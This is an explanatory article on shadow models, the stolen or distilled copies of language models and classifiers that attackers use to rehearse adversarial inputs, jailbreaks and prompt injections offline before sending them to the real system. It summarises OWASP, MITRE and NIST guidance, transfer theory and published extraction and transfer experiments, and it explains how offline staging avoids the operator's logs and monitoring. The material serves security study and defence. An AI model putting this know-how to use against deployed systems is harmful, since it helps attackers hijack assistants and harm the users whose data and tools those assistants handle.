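# Shadow models: how copied language models are used to prepare adversarial attacks and prompt injections

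## What a shadow model is and what an attacker gains from one

A shadow model is a copy of a deployed language model that an attacker runs privately and attacks in place of the original. The attacker steals the original's files or trains an imitation on its answers, looks for inputs that make the copy misbehave, and then sends only the finished inputs to the real system. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, describes this use of a stolen model in *LLM10*, the "Model Theft" entry in an earlier edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. In OWASP's description, a thief uses the model to "experiment undetected with adversarial inputs" and so to prepare prompt injections, which are texts that make a model follow the attacker's instructions. The description is one sentence long and includes no figure for how often such an attack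 works on the original. Most of the entry concerns lost intellectual property and how to keep the files safe.

The 2025 edition has no separate entry for model theft. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* merges it with denial of service and runaway bills, since all of these exploit a service that lets people run the model without limit. The examples still include copying a model through its interface and still use the term "shadow model", but OWASP dropped the sentence about staging prompt injections. It also dropped the examples of the break-in and the leaking employee. That makes sense for an entry about excessive use, but it means that only the advice on access controls still covers theft of the model files. Someone who knows only the 2025 list will think of a cloned model mainly as a business loss.

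Two other reference works do describe the rehearsal. *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its July 2026 release includes a tactic named "AI Attack Staging" and a technique named "Create Proxy AI Model", which attackers use to simulate complete access to the target "in a fully offline manner". MITRE adds that some staging is difficult to mitigate because it happens offline. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an attacker typically trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access to its internals, and carries the results over to the target. It also notes that copying a model is often a step toward another attack. In one demonstration it cites, researchers trained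 a shadow model of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned to evade the real one.

OWASP uses the term "shadow model" for what MITRE calls a "proxy" and NIST calls a "substitute" or "surrogate". Here, the *target* is the deployed model or system that the attacker wants to break, and a *surrogate* is any model the attacker runs locally in its place. A *shadow model* is a surrogate made from the target. A *public surrogate* is an openly available surrogate that was not copied from the target.

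"Shadow model" also has an older, different use in work on membership inference, where the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In the method that Vassilev and colleagues credit to Shokri and colleagues, the attacker trains many shadow models, sometimes thousands, on the same kind of task as the target. Because the attacker chose the training data for each, they can label which records were included. They use these labelled examples to train a classifier to distinguish how a model behaves on records it was trained on from how it behaves on other records, then apply the classifier to the target. The attacker does not search these shadow models for inputs that would break the original.

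### Weights, access and the kinds of attack

A language model consists of an architecture, which specifies its computations, and weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Together they determine how probable each next piece of text is. Anyone who has both can compute gradients, which show in what direction and how quickly small changes to the input would move a score of the model's output, such as the probability of an answer the developer wanted to prevent. An attacker can use gradients to adjust an image directly, because pixel values are close to continuous. Text comes in discrete units, so the attacker can only use gradients to find promising replacements and still has to test them.

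White-box access means access to a model's weights and gradients, and black-box access means seeing only its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data, so under their definition someone who has stolen only the weights is a "gray-box" attacker. The difference matters little when searching for adversarial inputs, because computing a gradient with respect to the input requires the weights and architecture but not the training data.

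After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually give it safety training so that it refuses some requests. They show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that people prefer. An *adversarial input* is an input designed to make a model err or misbehave. A *jailbreak* is an adversarial input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

Prompt injection aims instead to replace someone else's instructions with the attacker's. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In an indirect one, the attacker plants text in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for another person, who is often the one harmed. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.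 They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

### Where a surrogate comes from

An attacker who steals the weights has the target's exact parameters. OWASP lists several ways weights can leak: a misconfigured repository, a disgruntled employee, a failure at a supplier, or a side-channel attack, which infers a model's internals from indirect signals. The gradients an attacker computes on the stolen copy are the same as the original's, at least until the operator releases a new version.

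The other kind of shadow model is built from the target's answers. *Model extraction* means copying a model, or recovering parts of it, by querying it. For language models, the usual form is *distillation*, in which the attacker sends the target (the teacher) many prompts and trains another model (the student) on the answers. OWASP considers a 100 per cent replica impossible, and warns that prompts that are too unspecific yield useless data and that some answers will be fabrications. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical results by Jagielski and colleagues showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally intractable in general. These worst-case results do not rule out a copy that is good enough for some purpose, and Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of production language models, up to symmetries, through queries alone.

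A student reproduces the target's behaviour on the inputs that the attacker sampled. On other inputs, its answers depend on its own base model and training. Its *fidelity* is how closely its behaviour matches the target's, including the mistakes. Adversarial inputs tend to be very different from the ordinary prompts that fill a distillation set, so a student can agree with the target on nearly all everyday questions while the data provide little evidence of how either would respond to a strange one.

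A public surrogate only resembles the target, with a similar architecture, overlapping training text and perhaps similar safety training. But MITRE points out that organisations often train an open-source architecture on their own additional data, and that an attacker who learns which architecture they used can build a more realistic proxy. MITRE currently rates using an off-the-shelf model as "Feasible" and the two techniques that involve training a proxy as "Demonstrated". It rates none of the three as "Realized", a rating it gives to several neighbouring techniques. Vassilev and colleagues consider public surrogates a serious concern for language models in particular, because attackers have full access to open-weight models and some attacks found on them also work on closed systems.

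### From the copy to the target

An attacker first has to obtain the surrogate, and how much the defender can observe depends on its source. Stealing a model's weights leaves traces in access logs and outbound transfers where the weights are stored. Copying a model through its interface leaves traces in the target's query logs. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on deployed models, advises defenders to look for inputs that seem systematic, such as those that are very random, very uniform, or cover the whole input space, since these may mean that somebody is harvesting answers. An attacker can make the pattern harder to detect by using many accounts. MITRE also describes commercial resellers of model access, which mix traffic from different accounts and which attackers can use for large distillation campaigns. If the attacker downloads a public model, the target's operator normally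 can't observe it, because the files are on somebody else's server.

The target's operator cannot see the attacker search for a working input, because the search runs on the surrogate. The attacker changes an input, scores the surrogate's response, keeps the changes that helped and repeats for as long as the hardware and budget allow. MITRE notes that attackers who own their hardware control the whole environment and can be hard to trace. If they rent machines, the cloud provider might notice something.

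The attacker can also select candidates offline. A long search can produce more successful inputs than the attacker would want to send, so they might keep only those that work on more than one surrogate, read like ordinary prose, or get past a local stand-in for the target's filters. The candidates can also be existing attacks. MITRE mentions testing these on a proxy, without contacting the target, as a separate use.

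The operator gets direct evidence of the attack only in the last stage, when the attacker tries the candidates on the target, and there may be little of it. According to OWASP, a search on the live system appears in the logs as a series of slightly different inputs, often with the model's confidence rising over the series. An attack rehearsed on a shadow model doesn't leave that series in the logs, but the operator can still inspect the finished input, the output and any tools the model used. The sender of an indirect injection is harder to identify, because the text arrives inside a document and the account in the log belongs to the victim.

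If every candidate fails on the target, the attacker can use what they learned from the failures to search again on the surrogate. Each round adds to the target's record of the attempts, so an attacker with a poor surrogate loses some of the secrecy it was meant to provide.

### What the copy is worth

An attacker can do quite a lot without a copy. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that estimate gradients from the scores a model returns, or work from its final decisions alone, and report that recent ones can fool classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. For language models, an attacker with only query access can have a second model write and revise prompts against the target. Gradients therefore save effort, possibly a great deal, but attacks are possible without them. OWASP's rule of thumb is that an evasion attack takes thousands of queries if the attacker knows nothing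 about the model, and about a tenth as many if the attacker knows everything about it.

An attacker can make unlimited trials on a surrogate, while a live service may limit queries. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions with a service that allows one per minute takes about 167 hours, or roughly a week, during which somebody may notice. OWASP counts a transferred attack as needing zero queries to the target, but that figure covers only the search. Delivering the attack still takes at least one attempt.

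These advantages, and the absence of logs with them, are worth something only if the attack transfers, meaning that an input found on the surrogate also succeeds on the target. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed according to some stated judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model. Suppose that a share *p* of the attacker's candidates succeed on the target and that the attacker sends *k* of them. If the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

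1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 5 per cent and 20 candidates, this comes to about 64 per cent. With *p* at 1 per cent, the attacker needs about 100 candidates for the same chance, which takes less than two hours at one per minute. A transfer rate that looks negligible may therefore be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. However, the assumption of independence overstates the attacker's chances, because candidates from a single search tend to exploit the same weakness and will fail together if the target lacks it. For some attacks *k* is also close to one, such as an injection in an email that a particular person's assistant will read once, and their success depends almost entirely on the transfer rate.

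The value of a copy also depends on what the attacker wants from the target. Someone who has stolen the weights and only wants forbidden answers has little reason to go back to the original, because further training can remove the refusals from the copy. But the copy does not give access to other people's data or to the tools that the live system operates, so a thief of weights would naturally use it to prepare prompt injections, which is also the use that OWASP named. Someone with a distilled student or a public surrogate may still have reason to jailbreak the target, because their model may well be weaker, and a jailbreak prepared on it could unlock abilities in the target that their model lacks.

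### The model and the product around it

Even a perfect copy of the weights leaves out other parts of the product. A deployed assistant has a system prompt that outsiders normally do not see. It may read a company's documents, use tools, and pass its inputs and outputs through filters, while the operator monitors accounts and can suspend them. Some operators may also rephrase inputs before the model reads them. An input that reliably breaks the bare model can therefore fail to transfer to the full system, because a long set of instructions now precedes it or because a filter blocks the model's answer.

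The attacker can narrow this gap. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. In April 2026 MITRE added a technique for acquiring the configuration files of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). People sometimes leave these files publicly accessible, and they can include the system prompt, the list of tools and even credentials. With such a file and a surrogate, an attacker can build a fair imitation of the product and practise on it. Filters that are themselves models may be vulnerable to the same approach, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that their failures may correlate with those of the model they guard. Monitoring is harder to practise against because it depends on the operator's records of real use and on how staff respond to an alert, and an outsider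 usually has to trigger an alert to learn about these.

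## Theory: why an input that fools a copy can fool the original

Transfer is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the target is a filter of this kind that blocks an input when its score is positive. The attacker has an input with a score of *s* and wants to bring it down to zero.

Write *w* for the target's weights and *v* for the surrogate's. The gradient of a linear score is just its weights, so an attacker who can see only *v* moves the input a distance *e* in the direction opposite to *v*. The target's score then falls by

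*e* (*w* · *v*) / |*v*| = *e* |*w*| cos θ

where |*w*| is the length of the target's weight vector and θ is the angle between *w* and *v*. The attack succeeds once *e* reaches *s* / (|*w*| cos θ). With target weights of (3, 4), whose length is 5, and a score of 2 to overcome, the required steps are:

| Model the attacker uses | Weights | Cosine with the target | Step needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | (3, 4) | 1 | 0.40 |
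| Close copy | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Loose surrogate | (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Unrelated model | (4, −3) | 0 | never succeeds |

The loose surrogate ignores the second number in the input, but an attack prepared on it still works with a step two-thirds longer. With the unrelated model, the attacker moves the input parallel to the target's boundary, so the input never gets closer to it.

The attacker also has to decide when to stop. If the close copy gives the same starting score of 2, a step of 0.40 is just enough to fool the copy, but it lowers the target's score by only 1.92, so the attack narrowly fails. An attacker who can make a larger change will therefore go somewhat past the point where the copy is fooled.

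Random directions are much less likely to align closely in a high-dimensional space than in two dimensions. In a space of 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. If the gradients of separately trained models align much better than this, something other than chance must be causing it.

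### Neural networks

A neural network is close to linear over a small enough change to the input. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses this to extend the derivation. It replaces the score with the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is and which the attacker wants to raise. If *g* is the gradient of the target's loss, a step of length *e* along the surrogate's gradient raises that loss by about *e* |*g*| cos θ. An attacker with the target's own gradient could raise it by about *e* |*g*|, so the cosine, or gradient alignment, is the share of the white-box effect that transfers.

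The size of *g* depends only on the target. A target with large gradients is vulnerable to small changes computed on any reasonably well-aligned surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that constraining a model more tightly during training made its gradients smaller and the model harder to attack.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on the surrogate's complexity, or how freely it can fit irregularities in its training data. A very flexible surrogate has a bumpy loss, and the attacker's search may settle on a bump that would not exist if the surrogate had been trained on a slightly different sample. Attacks found on a more constrained surrogate depend less on the particular sample because its loss is smoother.

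To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to distinguish handwritten eights from nines. The target and the surrogate each trained on 5,900 images, with none in common, and the attacker never queried the target. Attacks built on simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when those surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data. Alignment also correlated with how much of the white-box damage the transferred attacks achieved. The main findings held for Android malware classifiers. However, attacks built on simpler surrogates needed larger changes to the input, and complexity is only comparable between models trained with the same learning algorithm. The result doesn't imply that a small language model is a better surrogate than a large one.

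An outside attacker cannot measure gradient alignment directly because that requires the target's gradients. The operator has access to them, and for an image or malware classifier could compare them with the gradients of likely public surrogates without running any attacks.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

According to a 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested early on that an input that fools one model can fool another because networks behave in a largely linear way and models trained for the same task learn similar functions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With two possible labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average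 of *y* · *f*(*x*) over the data is positive, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every input.

Some features are useful for classification but fragile. For example, a faint texture might be common in photographs of cats but easy to erase. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use the texture as readily as ears or tails. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features will fool both.

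Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture very slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a new class, labelled it with that class and trained a new network on the results. Most of these labels look wrong to a person. The new network still classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly when the researchers chose the new classes at random, and 43.7 per cent when they used a fixed rule that made the visible content of the pictures point to the wrong class. Normal training scored 95.3 per cent, but guessing would score only 10 per cent, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

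They then trained five architectures on pictures altered in this way to fool a single network. The better an architecture learned from those pictures, the more often attacks found on that network also fooled normally trained models of that architecture.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features don't explain every adversarial input. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured the rest in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They attacked one image classifier and checked how far each successful input shifted the answers of four others, trained the same way from different random starting weights. They call an input an "adversarial bug" if it barely affects the other four, because it exploits a flaw specific to the first classifier's weights. By the loosest of their three cut-offs, bugs made up about 64 per cent of successful attacks with the smallest changes they tried,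 about 40 per cent with changes three times as large, and 0.2 per cent with changes eight times as large.

Bugs, the adversarial inputs that do not transfer between models, are also easily undone by small changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues made inputs that would not transfer, then applied the random crops, small rotations and colour shifts that they had used in training. The attacked model went back to the correct answer for about 86 per cent of these inputs, but it kept the wrong label for about 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial inputs.

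Stolen weights have an advantage over every other surrogate because bugs and fragile features both carry over to a model with identical weights. A distilled student has different weights, so attacks that exploit its bugs should mostly fail on the target. The attacker instead has to change the input enough to affect features the two models share.

Researchers still disagree about how real the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and questions whether it can.

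*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) explains the shared weaknesses geometrically. Many different changes to the same input will fool a model, and together they form a region with many dimensions, called an adversarial subspace. The more dimensions two models' subspaces have, the more likely they are to overlap. A change can belong to a subspace even if it follows the gradient only loosely. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can have a cosine of α or more with the gradient, so up to 44 can have a cosine of at least 0.15.

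For two simple networks trained on handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, they found about 15, and only 2 carried over. Even so, an attack straight along the gradient transferred between the convolutional networks about 68 per cent of the time. The later paper *PubDef* (2023), on defending against transferred attacks, reports in an appendix some evidence from three pictures that such attacks occupy a space of few dimensions, at least when the surrogates had been trained to resist attack.

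The boundaries where the models change their answers were also close together. For one pair of digit classifiers, the first model's boundary was on average 1.64 units from an input in the adversarial direction, and the second model's boundary was 0.32 units from the first. When the second model had been trained on adversarial examples, this gap rose to 0.63 units. The attacks used steps of 5 units, more than enough to cross both boundaries.

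Transfer isn't inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish threes from sevens, and more than 60 per cent of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels so that the signs of their values matched in every seven and differed in every three. A quadratic model can rely completely on this clue, which a linear model cannot use. Both models were still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. This offers little protection to an operator whose model has been copied, because a good copy would rely on the same clue as the original. Tramèr and colleagues note that anyone who steals a close enough approximation of a model can attack whatever is vulnerable in the white-box setting.

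### A guarantee for distilled classifiers

*Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for distillation. The attacker trains a student on the target's outputs for a few inputs, including the input *x* they want to alter. They search the student for an adversarial input within a fixed distance of *x* and try it on the target. If it fails, they add it to the training set with the target's output, retrain the student and search again. Under certain conditions, a finite number of rounds must produce an attack that transfers to the target.

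The proof relies on all the candidates lying within a fixed distance of *x*. In an infinite sequence of them, some new candidate must eventually land very close to an earlier one. The student has already trained on the earlier one, and its probabilities there are within ε/4 of the target's. Let β be the maximum rate at which the gap between the student's and target's probabilities can change with distance. Once the two candidates are less than ε/(4β) apart, the gap at the new candidate is below ε. If the student's two highest probabilities there differ by more than 2ε, the target must assign the same wrong class.

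This requires the target to return full probabilities and the student to match them closely at every point queried so far. The same value of β must hold for all the students. The margin between the student's top two classes also must not shrink towards zero over successive rounds, although this isn't a stated condition of the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the search always succeeds on the student, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. If the target had no adversarial inputs near *x*, a student that imitated it closely enough would have none either, and the assumption would fail. The theorem therefore does not show that every classifier is breakable.

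The number of rounds, though finite, may be very large. Lukyanov and colleagues give no limit on it, and a worst-case limit based on crowding alone grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. The attack was much faster in their experiments. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, it needed an average of about 33 queries before it first succeeded with a small student, compared with 530 with a larger one. These averages include only successful attacks, and one configuration with very little starting data never succeeded.

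This is also not the silent rehearsal that OWASP described, because the attacker sends every failed candidate to the target.

### Where the theory stops for language models

Lukyanov and colleagues leave language models and services that return only a label to future work. Many language-model services don't return the full probabilities required. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families from a model comparison in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) because neither gives users any token probabilities.

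The linear derivation also assumes that the attacker can change the input by a small, continuous step, which is impossible with text. Two models may also split the same text into different tokens (the words or pieces of words they process), and then there is no obvious way to measure the angle between their gradients.

Most services sample each token from the model's probabilities, so the same input may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A jailbreak that works on the target 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A researcher who tries each input once would therefore record a much lower transfer rate than an attacker who keeps retrying would achieve.

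Deployed products cause a different problem because they surround an input with long instructions and documents, and the gradient for one piece of text depends on the rest of the context. The attacker needs text that works in many contexts, which a theorem about the neighbourhood of a single input *x* doesn't guarantee.

The argument from fragile features is probably weakest for refusals. It assumes that models learn from similar data, but developers choose their safety examples separately. Those examples cover only a small part of what a user could type. For other inputs, whether a model refuses depends on how its training generalised, and the theory doesn't require two models to generalise alike. A distilled student may lack the target's refusals if the attacker's prompts never triggered them. However, language models share much of their pre-training text, and experiments are needed to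 determine how much similar internal representations help jailbreaks transfer.

### Agreement on ordinary inputs

A copy that gives the same answers as the target on ordinary inputs may still be no use for preparing an attack. Suppose the target again has weights (3, 4) and the two numbers in every ordinary input are equal. A surrogate with weights (28, −21) then matches the target's score on all of these inputs, since 3*a* + 4*a* and 28*a* − 21*a* both equal 7*a*. But its weights point in the same direction as those of the unrelated model, (4, −3), so no step against them will lower the target's score. An attacker could detect the problem with an unusual query such as (1, 0), for which the target's score is 3 and the surrogate's is 28.

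Chlenski and colleagues looked for a comparable mismatch in real language models. They gave yes-or-no questions about short passages to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all released in 2024 or 2025. For each question they recorded the log-odds of the two answers, which measure how much more likely the model is to give one answer than the other. They also deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution, an estimate of how much the answer depended on it. To compare two models, they used *r*², the share of the variation in one model's figures explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

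Models that gave similar answers often based them on different parts of the text. The median *r*² across pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the figure for attributions to 0.168.

Some of this gap comes from pooling all the questions. Two models that are usually right will both lean towards yes when the correct answer is yes, and this alone makes their predictions correlate. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were much closer, at 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. When both models also answered correctly, the median was higher for attributions (0.559) than for predictions (0.214). So models' attributions don't always agree less than their predictions. But a high overall agreement score may mostly mean that both models tend to answer correctly, which is poor evidence that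 one is a faithful copy of the other.

Chlenski and colleagues also examined the open models' internal representations, which are more closely related to the geometry of transfer. Deleting a sentence shifted these representations by similar amounts across models, with a median *r*² of 0.843. How far the shift pointed towards yes or no was much less similar, with a median *r*² of 0.201.

None of this work involved testing an attack. Models that respond differently when a sentence is deleted probably also respond differently when an optimised string is inserted, which is a much less mild change, but that is an inference. Chlenski and colleagues also compared separately developed models, whereas a student trained on a target's answers might more often rely on the same parts of the text as the target.

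Agreement also varied greatly between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one part of the text most strongly supported the surrogate's answer, the surrogate correctly identified the passage sentence that most affected GPT-4o's answer 82 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent by chance. On the other prompts it did so 47 per cent of the time. The surrogate's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

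## Experiments with copied text classifiers and translation systems

Between 2016 and 2021, several groups of researchers copied a model by querying it, attacked the copy and then tried the same attacks on the original. These were the first direct tests of the method that OWASP describes. The experiments are dated, since each target was an image classifier, a text classifier or a translation service that could do only one thing. They are still useful because some report both how closely the copy matched the target and how often attacks transferred.

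### Hosted digit classifiers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a neural network that they could reach only through a commercial service. They uploaded 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically for its customers, and received a model that classified about 95 per cent of digits correctly. MetaMind did not reveal the architecture or weights and returned only a label for each picture. These restrictions were realistic, although the researchers had ordered the model themselves.

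The researchers trained a local substitute network on a few pictures and the target's labels for them. For each picture, they used the substitute's gradients to find the direction in which its output was most sensitive, moved the picture slightly in that direction, and used the target to label the result. These new pictures helped locate the boundaries where the target's output changed from one digit to another. Each round doubled the training set. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

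The researchers started one substitute from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six doublings of this set, or 6,400 queries, the substitute classified only 67 per cent of test digits correctly, but the target misclassified 78.72 per cent of the adversarial images made with it. Another substitute, started from 150 standard test images, reached 81.20 per cent accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24 per cent of its adversarial images.

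Papernot and colleagues also had Amazon and Google train digit classifiers. This time the substitute was a logistic regression, a simple linear model. After 800 queries, attacks developed on it fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19 per cent of the time and Google's 88.94 per cent. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which probably helped the attack. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, extends the method to other types of classifier and includes more attacks on both companies' platforms.

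All these rates required large changes to the images. The attacker could shift every pixel by 30 per cent of the range from black to white, which leaves a digit readable, but the change is easy to see. In tests on a local target, about 22 per cent of attacks transferred with a shift of 25 per cent, and about 85 per cent with a shift of 50 per cent.

The substitute's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its attacks transferred. In a test with traffic signs, attacks from a substitute with 60 per cent accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71 per cent accuracy. Papernot and colleagues also conclude that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect. That seems to understate the effect a little, since transfer rates for nine architectures ranged from about 43 to 76 per cent. The three lowest rates all came from networks without convolutional layers,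 which an attacker would be unlikely to choose for images.

### Copying with nonsense queries

This way of choosing queries does not work well for text, because one word cannot be changed gradually into another. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) found that an attacker does not need it. Their targets were built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly and that turns text into numerical representations. To fine-tune BERT, a developer adds a small layer for a particular task and trains the whole model further. The researchers fine-tuned the targets themselves and estimated what the queries would cost at Google's prices for similar services.

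The simulated attacker also started from the public BERT but had none of the target's training data. Depending on the version, it queried the target with random words or with text from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia queries were either sentences with some words replaced or paragraphs with a question made of words picked from the paragraph. The attacker sent as many queries as the target had training examples.

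| Task | Queries | Estimated price | Target's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 |

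The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on the third task, which uses F1 scores to measure how much the words of an answer overlap with the correct one. The yes-or-no copy is worse than its score suggests, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1 per cent. The copy reached 72.7 per cent with 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516. Returning only labels, without the target's probabilities, made little difference on the three classification tasks.

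Much of the copies' ability came from BERT rather than the target. A question-answering model without BERT's pre-training scored at most 58.9 after training on the same Wikipedia queries, while the copy that started from BERT scored 86.1.

Krishna and colleagues measured how the question-answering copies behaved on strange inputs, which matters for attacks, though they did not attack the copies. The Wikipedia copy's answers overlapped with the target's at an F1 of 86.6 on ordinary questions, but at only 59.2 on new nonsense questions of the kind it had trained on. For the copy trained on random words, the scores were 78.1 and 50.5.

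For comparison, the researchers trained five targets on the same data from different random starting points. These agreed with each other at 90.4 on ordinary questions, 53.0 on the Wikipedia nonsense and 41.2 on random words. So the copies were less like the target than a retrained model would be on ordinary questions, but more like it on nonsense, though only by about six to nine points. The copy and the target still disagreed on a large share of the nonsense questions.

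Later work reduced the number of queries. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) queried the target with Wikipedia sentences that were relevant to its task and different from one another. After 536 queries that returned only labels, their copy of a film-review classifier gave the same answer as the target on 86.5 per cent of test reviews. They report that random words did not work well in their experiments, so nonsense queries may work only when a great many are sent.

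### Attacks found on copied text classifiers

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) added the second stage. The researchers fine-tuned BERT models to judge the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews and to sort news stories and blog posts by topic. To copy each model, they sent it Amazon reviews or news articles and trained another BERT model on the probabilities it returned. At Google's prices, sending one query per example in the original model's training set would have cost from $7 for the blog classifier (7,098 queries) to $520 for the Yelp classifier (520,000 queries).

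They then used the copy's gradients to find the words that most affected its answer and put typing errors into them. With the smaller query budget, the target misclassified between 35.5 per cent (Yelp) and 64.9 per cent (blogs) of the altered texts. With five times as many queries, the copy's accuracy for blogs rose from 88.2 to 92.8 per cent, and the target's misclassification rate rose to 76.5 per cent. For Trustpilot, where the copy was already about as accurate as the target, the extra queries did not raise the rate.

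He and colleagues compare these results with three "black-box" attacks, which succeeded between 16.1 and 52.9 per cent of the time at the smaller budget. The researchers appear to have run these attacks on the same copy without using its gradients, because their success also changed with the number of queries used to build the copy. The methods also make different kinds of edits. The comparison therefore suggests that gradients and well-chosen typing errors help, but it does not show how much an attacker gains from the copy itself. It would also have been useful to know how often the target fails when the typing errors are in random words.

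Their most useful result for a defender comes from varying the architectures. All the rows below are for the news classifier. BERT-large is a bigger version of BERT-base, and RoBERTa and XLNet are other public models from the same period.

| Target | Copy | Copy's accuracy (%) | Attacks that transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5 | 47.5 |
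| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9 | 42.7 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5 | 36.4 |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3 | 34.4 |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7 | 32.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7 | 27.7 |

The copies' accuracies are all within two points of each other, but the best transfer rate is more than twice the worst. An attacker who checked only how accurately a copy classified news stories couldn't tell how well its attacks would transfer. A stronger copy isn't always a better surrogate, either. Krishna and colleagues found that attackers got more accurate copies by starting from BERT-large, even when the target was a BERT-base, but the BERT-base copy was clearly the better surrogate for attacks on a BERT-base target.

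### Imitations of Google, Bing and Systran

In those text experiments, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied and attacked translation services in public use.

They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score that compares a system's output with a human translation. The score depends on how many of the output's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the human translation, and it is reduced if the output is too short. An identical text scores 100, but good systems score much lower because most sentences have many acceptable translations. Inter-system BLEU replaces the human translation with another system's output, so it measures how similarly two systems translate, whether or not they translate well.

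Wallace and colleagues first tested copying on their own German-to-English models. Two models trained on the same human translations, but from different random starting points, had an inter-system BLEU of 62.1. A copy and its target reached up to 70.5 in the paper's text, or 69.7 in its table. Even a copy with a different architecture and queries from a different source reached 63.2.

A copy resembles its target more than a twin model trained on the same data as the target does. This is probably because human translators phrase similar things in many ways, so two models trained separately on their translations can come to prefer different phrasings for a new sentence. A copy learns from the target's own choices, including its mistakes. Machine translations are also simpler than human ones and so easier to learn from. Wallace and colleagues give this as the reason one of their copies learned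 faster than its target had.

For the live services, they collected German translations of about 4.5 million English sentences and trained one copy per service. All three copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on news text and within 0.9 on transcripts of talks, a kind of text not in their training data. A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English system scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for Google's system and 15.1 for the best public system at the time.

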